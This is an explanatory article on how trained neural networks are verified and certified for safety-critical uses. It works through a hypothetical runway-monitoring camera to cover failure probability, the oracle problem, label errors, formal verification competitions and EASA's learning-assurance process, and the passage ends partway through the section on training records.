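# Verifying neural networks through development processes and test-based reliability estimates

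## What does it mean to verify a system that was trained rather than programmed?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Engineers use these networks to recognise objects in camera images, help fly aircraft and drive vehicles, and generate text. If a wrong output could injure someone, a regulator or a customer has to decide whether the network is good enough to go into service. Engineers call the work behind that decision verification and validation.

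Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones for the intended use. Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, use the usual shorthand of building the product right for verification and building the right product for validation.

On each landing approach, a neural network in a hypothetical aircraft uses camera images to report once, at a fixed point before touchdown, whether the runway is clear. The requirement allows a wrong report on at most one approach in 1,000. Verification means checking whether the network meets that limit. Validation means asking whether "clear" should rule out deer and dropped luggage as well as aircraft and vehicles, or whether one in 1,000 is strict enough.

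### Written code and trained weights

Developers of airborne software follow the DO-178C standard, and much of the work it requires is reading. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) sets out the rule for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. Developers must trace each system requirement through more detailed software requirements to source code and tests, and trace each piece of source code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works. If a hand-written program rejects a runway image, a reviewer can find the line responsible and check which requirement it serves.

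A network has no such line. Its building block, as Mackall and colleagues describe it, is a unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Many of these units, feeding one another in layers, make up the network. To set the weights, developers need data, an objective and an optimiser. In the runway case the data would be images from past approaches, each with a label, "clear" or "not clear", that a person has attached. The objective is a number that grows as the network's outputs stray from the labels; a common choice is the mean of the squared differences. The optimiser works out how that number would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

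new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

It repeats this until a stopping rule applies, such as an error below a set limit or a fixed number of rounds. The developers then freeze the weights, which were set without anyone writing a rule about runways.

The NASA engineers had a fairly easy version of the problem. Their network approximated 26 coefficients that describe how an F-15 research aircraft responds in flight, using inputs such as speed, altitude and angle of attack, and a detailed simulation of the aircraft supplied the right answers. The requirements could therefore be numerical: a largest error below roughly 15% of each variable's range, and a root-mean-square error below roughly 5%. The guide warns that a low mean squared error does not show adequate training over the whole range of flight conditions, since a good average can hide large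 errors in part of that range. In the sample rows that the guide prints, the test points lie halfway between training points, and the required outputs are, to within rounding, the averages of the neighbouring training values. Passing that test is evidence that the network interpolates smoothly, but not that the simulation matches the aircraft. To check the match, the engineers had to use simulators with real flight hardware and finally the aircraft itself.

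For the runway camera, we have only a collection of pictures that people have labelled, not a simulation that gives the right answer for every image. Working out what we can check a network against in that situation is a separate problem.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that nobody can in practice match the values of automatically tuned weights to particular functions of the network, so the network cannot meet the tracing objectives of DO-178C. The standard's code coverage checks also reveal little, because a network's code is a short run of simple arithmetic that every input passes through. The paper cites a case in which a single random input exercised all of the code. Any errors would be in the weights. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) at the aviation company Xwing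 similarly conclude, in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, that the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them.

Zietsman puts much of the blame on non-determinism, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. That is true of language models, which usually pick their words partly by chance, but not of the runway camera's network. Zhang and Li (2020), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, point out that a network which learns only during development is deterministic once its weights are fixed. Even controllers that go on learning in flight behave the same way given the same starting conditions and inputs, according to Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. An engineer can therefore repeat a test of the runway network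 exactly, but can't explain the result by pointing to a requirement.

Dmitriev and colleagues find a way to satisfy the existing rules. They treat the trained network as a finished design that the software team receives and implements, so its weights serve as the most detailed layer of requirements. DO-178C grades software from Level A, for catastrophic failures, to Level E, for failures with no effect on safety. At Level D it sets no objectives for that detailed layer, so untraceable weights break no rule. The argument holds because the standard has few requirements for software whose failure would have only minor effects. A runway monitor that pilots relied on would be unlikely to stay at Level D.

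### What NASA's engineers concluded

NASA met this difficulty around 2002, when two of its centres, Dryden and Ames, were working on the Intelligent Flight Control System, which used neural networks to help an aircraft cope with damage such as a stuck rudder. Some of the networks had frozen weights, while others kept learning in flight. Mackall and colleagues largely left the learning networks to further research. For the frozen ones, they took NASA's ordinary practice and added checks at each stage. Developers were to state the learning algorithm and the acceptable error, make sure the training data covered the whole domain, test on data independent of the training set, and confirm that loading the weights into the aircraft's computer had not altered them. Their guide also gives a rule for the quantity of training data, 100 examples per weight for an error of 1%, which means a network with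 ten million weights would need a billion examples.

Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) surveyed the research a year later in *Verification and validation of neural networks*. They wrote that training a network and then testing it on similar data was enough to accept it in most cases, but not enough to certify a system on which safety or a mission depended. This was an engineering judgement about what a certifier could reasonably accept, not a measured accident rate. They found several experimental methods, none of them dominant. Taylor (2005), in *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, started from the position that no standards existed for the task. NASA had commissioned the research behind the book to help fill that gap. Pullum, Taylor and Darrah (2007) followed with *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks*.

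Aviation has been slow to turn such guidance into a standard. Zietsman reports second-hand that ED-324, the first aviation standard devoted to AI, was still in development in mid-2026, with a target date of December 2026.

### Failure as a frequency

If nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do, the practical question becomes how often it will be wrong. Reliability engineering had terms for this before the current interest in neural networks.

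| Term | Meaning | In the runway case |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | One occasion on which the system has to do its task | One landing approach |
| Oracle | Whatever decides whether an output is correct | A trusted record of what was on the runway |
| Failure | An output that the oracle marks as wrong | "Clear" with something on the runway, or the reverse |
| Operational profile | The probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use | The mix of airports, weather, light and obstacles |
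| Probability of failure on demand | The chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its use | At most 0.001, if the network meets its target |
| Reliability | The probability of working without failure over a stated number of demands or period of use | The chance of, say, 100 correct reports in a row |

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, as a sum over all possible inputs x:

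pfd = Σ P(x) × [1 if the output for x is wrong, 0 if it is right]

Here P(x) is the operational profile. Machine learning researchers call this sum the generalisation error, the rate at which a network errs on inputs in general and not only on its training examples. If demands are drawn independently from the profile, the fraction that fail approaches the pfd as the number of demands grows.

Because the formula includes P(x), the pfd depends on how the network is used as well as on the network itself. Suppose the runway network is wrong on one approach in 5,000 in good light and on one in 200 in rain or at dusk. If a tenth of an airport's approaches happen in rain or at dusk, the pfd is 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00068, and the network meets its target. If the share is three tenths, the pfd is 0.00164, and the network does not meet the target. *Reliability is a user-specific property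 of large language models* (2026) adds that users may also disagree about what counts as a failure, so an assessment has to specify both the use and the definition of failure before the pfd can be interpreted.

Reliability can be calculated from the pfd if demands are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. With a pfd of p, the probability of n demands without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A network exactly at the target of 0.001 has a 90% chance of getting through 100 approaches without a failure and a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. The target of "at most one failure in 1,000 demands" therefore limits the long-run average. A network that just meets it has about a one-in-four chance of failing twice or more in any given 1,000 approaches.

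The target is realistic for software. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to meet the same pfd of 10⁻³.

A useless system could also meet this target. Suppose something is on the runway on only one approach in 2,000. A box with no camera that always reports "clear" would be wrong only on those approaches and would easily meet the target. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems and the source of the pfd, avoids this problem by defining the pfd as the probability that a system cannot perform its safety function when it is needed. For the runway camera, that means when there is something to report. A real requirement would set a separate limit for those approaches. The invented case uses a single figure because the arithmetic is the same whichever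 set of demands one counts.

### Proof, process and tests

We can gain confidence that a system meets a requirement like this one in three ways: by proving it mathematically, by showing that the developers worked in an adequate way, or by testing the system and counting failures.

Proof gives the strongest result where it applies, because it covers every input that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods, the techniques for constructing such proofs, for systems with high safety demands. They also note that the edition current when they wrote did not recommend AI techniques in those systems, so it could not be used to verify neural networks.

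*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute in January 2016, explains why proof transfers badly to systems that learn. Its example of successful verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers have checked mathematically against a formal specification. Such a proof shows that a system's behaviour meets a requirement if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. Those assumptions are fairly safe for conventional software, which runs on a machine whose workings its designers know, but less so for a vehicle or an aircraft, which moves through surroundings its designers only partly know. Someone also has to state the requirement formally, and no formula picks out the images that show a clear runway. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees for learned systems, but mostly under unrealistic assumptions, and even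 then the sample sizes required are too large to be practical.

The survey therefore suggests that software engineering methods and standards, rather than formal verification, may be the best way to gain high confidence in large and complex AI systems. It offers no evidence for this, and it allows that proof might instead be best in the long run but too expensive for the leading teams when it is needed. Ten years later, its remarks about particular tools are dated, but formal verification still needs a formal requirement. Researchers can prove narrower things about networks, for instance that no brightness change below a stated size will alter a network's report on one particular image. Such a proof covers only that image and its near copies, and doesn't establish whether the original report was right.

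Process evidence covers how the weights were produced, since nobody can review ten million opaque weights directly. A reviewer can ask where the runway images came from, who labelled them, what happened when two labellers disagreed, and whether the weights on the aircraft are the ones the engineers tested. Gariel and colleagues propose basing certification on this kind of tracing, linking requirements, data, software, training and test results, where DO-178C links requirements to lines of code.

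People relied on process evidence to judge software before neural networks. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* observes that developers of software for the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets a numerical dependability requirement. Those who approve such software have to rely on something else, and a disciplined development process is the obvious candidate. It is less clear how much that process is worth as evidence, since a careful team can still produce a bad network, and complete development records don't establish its failure rate. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini listed "injecting some rigour" into the use of process evidence among the tasks still facing researchers.

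Test evidence yields a failure rate without requiring any insight into the weights. The engineer presents the network with demands, uses the oracle to mark each output, and divides the number of failures by the number of demands. If the demands are independent draws from the operational profile, this proportion estimates the pfd. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) notes that the test set has to represent the operational profile statistically and that a claim of high reliability requires a large number of samples.

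Verifying trained systems relies mostly on process and test evidence because neither requires anyone to understand the weights or to write a complete formal specification. But the two kinds of evidence aren't independent. If a few hundred of the approaches in the test set had also been in the training set, the network would probably do better on those than on new ones, and the failure count would be too low. An assessor could discover this only from the records of how the developers had split their data.

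## What can a network be checked against when nobody has specified its behaviour?

The developers of the runway camera have a target failure rate and labelled pictures, but no specification, which would state the required output for each input. Verification compares a system's behaviour with its specification, but engineers choose neural networks for tasks that nobody can specify completely. They therefore have no complete standard to check a network against.

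Whether correct behaviour can be specified depends on the task, not on whether a network performs it. A simulation supplied the right answers for NASA's F-15 network, but the runway camera has no such simulation. A hand-written program for the camera's job would lack a specification too. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) doubted that anyone would ever formalise every specification of a complex autonomous system, and saw more promise in designs that monitor the system while it runs.

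Even a detailed specification can miss what its writers wanted. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) calls the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they manage to specify the "semantic gap". If the runway requirement were to report any object more than 30 centimetres across, a network could meet it perfectly and still be no use to the airline. It would have to report a drifting plastic bag but could ignore a steel bolt that might wreck an engine.

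The argument also implies only that verification of the runway network will be incomplete, not that it is impossible. Verification needs a standard to compare behaviour with, but that standard need not cover every input. An engineer with a rule for one kind of image can verify the network against that rule. The value of this verification depends on which errors each partial standard fails to detect.

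### The oracle problem

Testing doesn't require a full specification, only an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the outputs that actually appear are right. People can often serve as the oracle without being able to state a rule, as most of us can when telling a deer from a shadow. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, pointed out that testers tended to assume that an oracle exists. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. One of her examples is a program written to find an unknown answer, since nobody would need the program if they already had the answer.

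Researchers now use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of determining the correct output for a test. For the runway camera, the difficulty is partly the cost of having someone label every test image. Some images are also hard to label. A person looking at a picture taken at dusk, in rain and from two kilometres away may not know whether the runway is clear, so the answer has to come from another source, such as a vehicle that inspected the runway at the time. A test set contains only images that somebody was able to label, so it may well have too few of the hard ones.

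Weyuker's remedy was a pseudo-oracle, a second program written for the same task by a separate team. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. This also works with two networks, but their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if they learned from the same labels, because both may have learned the same mistakes.

### Labelled data

When nobody can write down the rule a network should follow, a labelled data set serves as an implicit specification. It specifies the required output for each image it contains and nothing else. Many sets of weights can satisfy it equally well, and even identical training pipelines can produce networks that behave differently on new images.

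Some of the labels will also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets of ten widely used data sets. The rate is at least 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. An algorithm flagged examples where a trained model's predictions cast doubt on the label, and paid reviewers confirmed about half of these as errors. Both error rates are minimums because the reviewers checked only the flagged labels.

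Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, started from the classifiers' errors instead. They went by hand through every remaining mistake that a few of the best models made on ImageNet, and judged that nearly half were not mistakes at all. In some cases the photograph had more than one valid label and the model had chosen one that the data set did not list. (Benchmarks for language models suffer from flawed graders in much the same way.)

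Label errors at this rate far outnumber the failures allowed by a target of one in 1,000. If 330 of 10,000 test images have wrong labels and the network is wrong on 10 others, the test shows 340 failures. That is 3.4%, or 34 times the limit, even though the network meets the limit. The team can correct this by re-examining the 340 images where the network and the label disagree. But if the label and the network are wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement to examine. This is likely when labellers make a consistent mistake. If they regularly overlooked small drones, the network will have learned to overlook them too, and the test will count each missed drone as a success.

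### Partial specifications

In *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*, Salay and Czarnecki (2019) accept that a perception task may be impossible to specify completely. They argue that partial specifications are usually possible, and that developers could use them at several points in building a network.

No definition of "pedestrian" covers everyone, but no pedestrian is four metres tall or moves at 100 kilometres an hour. An engineer can check a detector's reports against such facts on millions of unlabelled frames. The check would catch a detector that mistakes the giant figure on a billboard for a person. But it only tests the pedestrians that the detector reports, so it would not catch a detector that overlooks a child between two parked cars, which is a worse error for a braking system.

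A metamorphic relation is a partial specification of how two or more outputs must relate to each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the idea in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). You may not know the sine of 1.3, but you know it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so if a program gives different values for the two, at least one is wrong.

For the runway camera, one such relation is that flipping an image left to right must not change the report. If N(x) is the network's report on image x, then:

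N(mirror image of x) = N(x)

Suppose the engineers run 10,000 unlabelled images and their mirror images through the network, and the two reports differ for 40 pairs. The runway is either clear in both images of a pair or blocked in both, so exactly one report in each of those 40 pairs is wrong. The engineers have found 40 errors without labelling anything. In the other 9,960 pairs, the reports are either both right or both wrong, and the test doesn't show which.

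We can't turn the 40 errors into a failure rate for real approaches, because all of them might be on mirror images, with the painted runway numbers back to front, that no aircraft will ever encounter. The box that always reports "clear" also satisfies this relation on every image. To catch it, the engineers need a relation under which the report has to change. They could paste a truck onto a clear runway and require the report to switch to "not clear", a test the box would always fail. But a network might pass by responding to the sharp edges of the pasted picture and not the truck.

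### How much change should a network tolerate?

A relation of this kind assumes that a change to the input does not alter the correct answer. This clearly holds when an image becomes 5% darker, but not when it becomes so dark that nothing is visible. The engineer has to set a limit somewhere in between.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) checks networks against human perception. Its principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. The researchers showed about 2,000 people images altered in eight common ways, and worked out from their answers how much of each change people could tolerate. From this they derived two kinds of requirement that a computer can check. One is that the network stays as accurate as before within the tolerated range, and the other is that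 it keeps giving the same answers. When they applied these requirements to 13 existing image classifiers, they found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

This replaces an arbitrary limit with a measured one, but the measurement is specific to the images and people in the experiment. A team working on runways would have to repeat the experiment with runway images, and perhaps with pilots. The principle also sets no requirement for a network where people fail, so an airline that bought the camera because it works better than a pilot's eyes in fog would get no requirement for fog.

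### Rules extracted from the network

Another approach is to derive a readable description of the network's behaviour from the trained network itself. Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, tried this on the network in NASA's F-15 project that kept learning in flight. That network divides its inputs into cells by assigning each input to the cell with the nearest centre. For each cell, they found the smallest and largest value of each variable among the training points in it, and combined these ranges into an if-then rule. One rule covers speeds between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, altitudes between about 20,271 and 21,234 feet, and narrow ranges of two angles, and gives a range for each output under those conditions.

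An engineer can compare such rules with the project's requirements. Speed and altitude never reach zero within the ranges the aircraft is meant to fly in, so a rule whose range includes zero is worth investigating. Darrah and colleagues explain that such a rule could arise if the network starts with its first two units set to zero, because some of its cells may then stretch beyond the permitted conditions.

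The rules only approximate the network. On a standard data set of 150 iris flowers from three species, the rules and the network agreed on 82% of classifications. For the flight data, the team had not yet found a good way to measure accuracy. The printed rules also leave gaps. Two neighbouring rules cover angles of attack from 1.2545 to 1.8311 and from 1.8323 to 2.1414, so an angle of 1.832 matches neither, though the network would still produce an output. More exact rules would close the gaps, but the team warns that they might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

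Extracted rules also describe what the network does, so whoever checks them still has to know what it should do. Checking them was feasible for a network with a handful of inputs, such as speed and altitude, but a reviewer would learn very little from a rule made of ranges for thousands of pixel values.

### What a proof settles

An engineer may be able to prove that a network has a property if the property can be stated precisely. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which researchers built 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

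Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex*. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is almost straight ahead and closing. It applies whenever the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, with both aircraft above stated speeds.

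Properties like this share a general form, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write as:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

Here X is the set of inputs, f(x) is the network's output and ψ is the condition the output must meet. X contains too many points to test one by one, so testing can only sample it. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, computes bounds on the output for all of X at once.

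Their example shows how this works and why it is hard. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂. Adding the two ranges puts z between −4 and 4, but z equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. If the property to verify is that z stays below 3, adding the ranges can't confirm it, although it is true. A better verifier tracks how each quantity depends on the original inputs and gets the exact range.

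Real networks also pass each sum through a nonlinear function. In ACAS Xu this is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The verifier encloses the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines, which loosens the limits it calculates. When the limits are too loose to settle the property, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a given unit's sum is negative and one where it is positive, and recalculates. Each split can double the number of cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 units. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

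The tools have improved greatly. The properties and networks combine into 186 verification problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Researchers now compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. Each refutation includes a specific encounter in which the network breaks the rule, so a developer knows where to look.

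A proof of the head-on property rules out the wrong advice at every point in the property's range. It does not cover encounters outside that range, and it does not show that the sensors measured the distance correctly or that the turn the network recommends avoids the collision. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its numbers.

### Why "a pedestrian" resists proof

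People could write the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. The corresponding property for a car's camera would be that the network reports a pedestrian for every image that shows one. The output condition is simple, but, as with a clear runway, nobody can state in terms of pixel values which images belong in X. A rule that did so would itself be a pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

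Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, the narrower property that a network gives the same answer for one labelled image and all its near copies. The permitted distance from the original is often tiny. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns indoor robots whose cameras move slightly. Its designers give the examples of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, but any real camera moves more than this. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties in the set.

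A more ambitious approach is to generate the images with a second network. In an aircraft taxiing problem, a generator produces a camera view from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs, so an engineer can again write properties about positions and angles. Nine tools settled all 60 such properties, proving 59 and refuting one. The proofs cover every picture the generator can produce from the stated inputs, but someone still has to test whether real taxiways look like those pictures.

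### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The 2026 competition tested 13 tools on networks of very different sizes. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois.

| Network | Number of weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten written rules about encounters | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after a slight change to the image | 123 proved of 200 |
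| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after a slight change to the image | None proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after a slight change to the image | 127 proved, 33 refuted, of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to some or all pixels | 18 proved of 18 |

Size isn't the only thing that affects how many properties the tool can prove. It proved every property of the largest network and little more than half of those for networks about 2,000 times smaller. The vision transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines, and the designers of that problem set had deliberately removed the easy cases. The percentages therefore don't compare the networks fairly. VGG16 was already in the previous year's competition, which the same tool won (Kaulen, Ladner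 and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Outside the competition, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports experiments on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights.

The traffic-sign results show that ordinary accuracy implies little about robustness. Two of the three classifiers got more than 95% of German test signs right, but the tool found harmful small changes for most of the images and change sizes it tried.

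Memory is one practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard tools have to fit a network's weights and their own calculations on a single graphics processor, and that the weights alone of one very wide layer can take up 4 gigabytes. Sharing the weights between two processors cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. Sharing helps less when the verifier has to split cases, because its own bookkeeping for each unit then uses most of the memory.

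Developers can also train a network to make it easier to prove things about, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It labels 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, a verifier can also prove that the correct label would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. When the limit is 8/255, a network of the same design labels only 57.2% of images correctly, and the verifier can prove that the correct label would stay the same for 35.5%.

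Text is harder still because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them, and proof becomes practical only if the permitted inputs have a compact description, such as a simple grammar. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on the attention calculations in single early layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, but not on the text that the model produces.

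Verifiers are programs and have errors too. The competition's judges penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner, either because the answer was wrong or because a claimed refutation lacked a valid example. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, and no other tool produced an example to contradict it. But the designers of that problem set had already removed the images for which they could find such examples, and they warn that the set may fail to expose a faulty verifier. The competition therefore has no oracle to check those 77 answers against. Its organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

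## What must a development process contain to count as adequate?

Nobody can prove that the runway network is correct for every image it might receive, so whoever approves it also has to look at how its developers built it. Process adequacy is the degree to which the development steps and records meet the objectives set by a standard or regulator. These objectives vary by system, so records that satisfy those for a cabin reading light would fall far short of those for an autopilot. Aviation has had such objectives for hand-written software for decades. Regulators and engineers are now working out which of them don't work for trained networks and what should replace them.

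### How written software earns approval

Under DO-178C, safety engineers first assess the worst effect that a function's failure could have on the aircraft. This assessment sets the assurance level, a grade of rigour for the software's development. The level determines which objectives the developers must meet, and they keep records to show that they have met each one. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level.

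| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, with proof that it matters on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a large rise in the crew's workload | 62 | Every statement |
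| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

The records start with a plan that the developers and the authority agree on. They also include requirements, design, code, review notes, test results and tables that link each layer to the next. Someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 objectives at Level A but only 5 at Level C.

A single line of code can illustrate structural coverage, the last column of the table. Suppose a hand-written program passes the network's report to the cockpit and contains the instruction "if the report is 'not clear' and the camera is healthy, sound the warning". One test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough at Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the report condition false, and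 one with only the camera condition false.

Engineers write these tests from the requirements, not from the code, so they can measure coverage to look for behaviour that no requirement specifies. If the whole set of tests leaves a line unexecuted, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

### Which objectives a network breaks

Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network cannot meet the tracing objectives and meets the coverage objective trivially. Full coverage of written software means that the requirements account for all of the code, but a single run of the runway network is enough to achieve full coverage.

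SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft equipment in the United States and Europe, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compares existing aerospace standards with machine learning development. The committee's later presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies the detailed design, which training produces, as the point where the two diverge.

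A new process only has to cover the layer where data and training replace a written design. Existing processes still work for the layers above and below it. Engineers can still derive the network's requirements from the aircraft's, and once they have frozen the weights, the program that runs the network is ordinary software.

### The W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described such a process, which it calls learning assurance, in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (second issue, March 2024). The levels classify systems by the AI's authority, not the severity of its failures. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems can act under human oversight. Learning assurance consists of planned steps that give enough confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network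 performs as required on new inputs and under disturbance.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements through design to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Development can instead follow a W, which EASA traces to a 2020 joint project on neural networks. In the first half, the developers train a network and verify it on their own computers. In the second half, they convert it into a version that the aircraft's computer can run, and they verify that version too.

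At first, EASA will not accept networks at Level A or B, or networks that keep learning in service. Conventional practice lets designers give a part a lower level if an independent part backs it up, but EASA doesn't allow this for components that contain a network. The runway network would therefore be ineligible if a false "clear" could lead directly to a collision. To be eligible, it has to be an additional aid, with pilots still looking at the runway themselves, so that a wrong report would have a major effect at worst. We assume that the safety assessment has put it at Level C for this reason.

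### Operating conditions and data requirements

The team begins with a plan for learning assurance, which sets out how it will meet each objective. It must then state the conditions in which the network has to work. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain, and those for the component containing the network the operational design domain (ODD). For example, an aircraft may have to land in snow even if the network cannot handle it. The ODD then excludes snow, and the component needs a way to detect snow and withdraw its report.

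For the camera, the ODD would give ranges for visibility, rain, the height of the sun and the runway surface, and for camera effects such as contrast and blur from vibration. One range may depend on another. For example, the team might allow dusk only when visibility exceeds five kilometres. This step produces a table of parameters and ranges, and notes from the specialists who reviewed it. EASA wants the team to reassess the table near the end of the project, but most later tests take their conditions from it, so they are unlikely to reveal a condition that everybody forgot.

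The team also writes data quality requirements, which cover the source of the images, how people label them, how accurate the labels must be, how to prevent file corruption and how independent the test images must be. EASA lists these topics but leaves the applicant to propose most of the numbers. For the runway camera, the hardest number to set is the permitted rate of label errors, since wrong labels can easily outnumber the failures the target allows. The team might require two people to label each test image independently and to settle disagreements using a runway inspection log.

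### Collecting and dividing the images

EASA requires the data to be both complete and representative. To assess completeness, a team can divide the ODD into boxes and count the images in each. With five levels of light, four bands of visibility, four kinds of weather and six kinds of object (counting "nothing there" as one), the runway camera's ODD has 5 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 480 boxes. A reviewer can then see which are empty.

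Representative data contain each condition in the same proportion as in use. A set with 50 images in every box would be complete but unrepresentative, since a deer on a wet runway at dusk would be as common as an empty runway at noon. A team that wants both needs either a very large collection or a record of how heavily it oversampled each box, so that it can correct the failure count later.

Standard statistical tests can compare how a simple quantity, such as brightness, is distributed in the data and in use. They are less useful for whole images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA accepts, based on evidence from the European research project MLEAP, that judging completeness usually takes a lot of expert work. The record of this step will therefore include expert opinions as well as counts.

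Traceability here means that the team can link every image in its final collection back to the flight it came from, through each crop, correction and deletion. EASA requires each of these operations to be reproducible.

The team then divides the images into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate networks, and it keeps the test set for the final check. The name "validation set" is misleading, since the set isn't used to check whether the requirements are right. For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the other two, although EASA might accept some overlap at low levels.

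A team that divided its pictures at random could obey this rule and still test the network on near copies of its training images, because two pictures taken a second apart on the same landing are different data points. Dividing the pictures by airport or by day would be safer.

A test set can also lose its independence through use. EASA warns that this may happen when a poor result leads the team to change the data or the training, and that the team may then need a new test set. An auditor would be helped by a log of every use of the test set, in addition to the list of which image went into which set.

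### Training records and the generalisation bound

Before training, the team records the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the objective it will minimise, how it will choose the starting weights and the performance it expects on each data set. Afterwards it keeps the training curves, which show how the error fell, and the results on the validation set. It must also show that repeating the training produces a similar network. If it later prunes the network by removing weights, it must assess how the network's behaviour changed.

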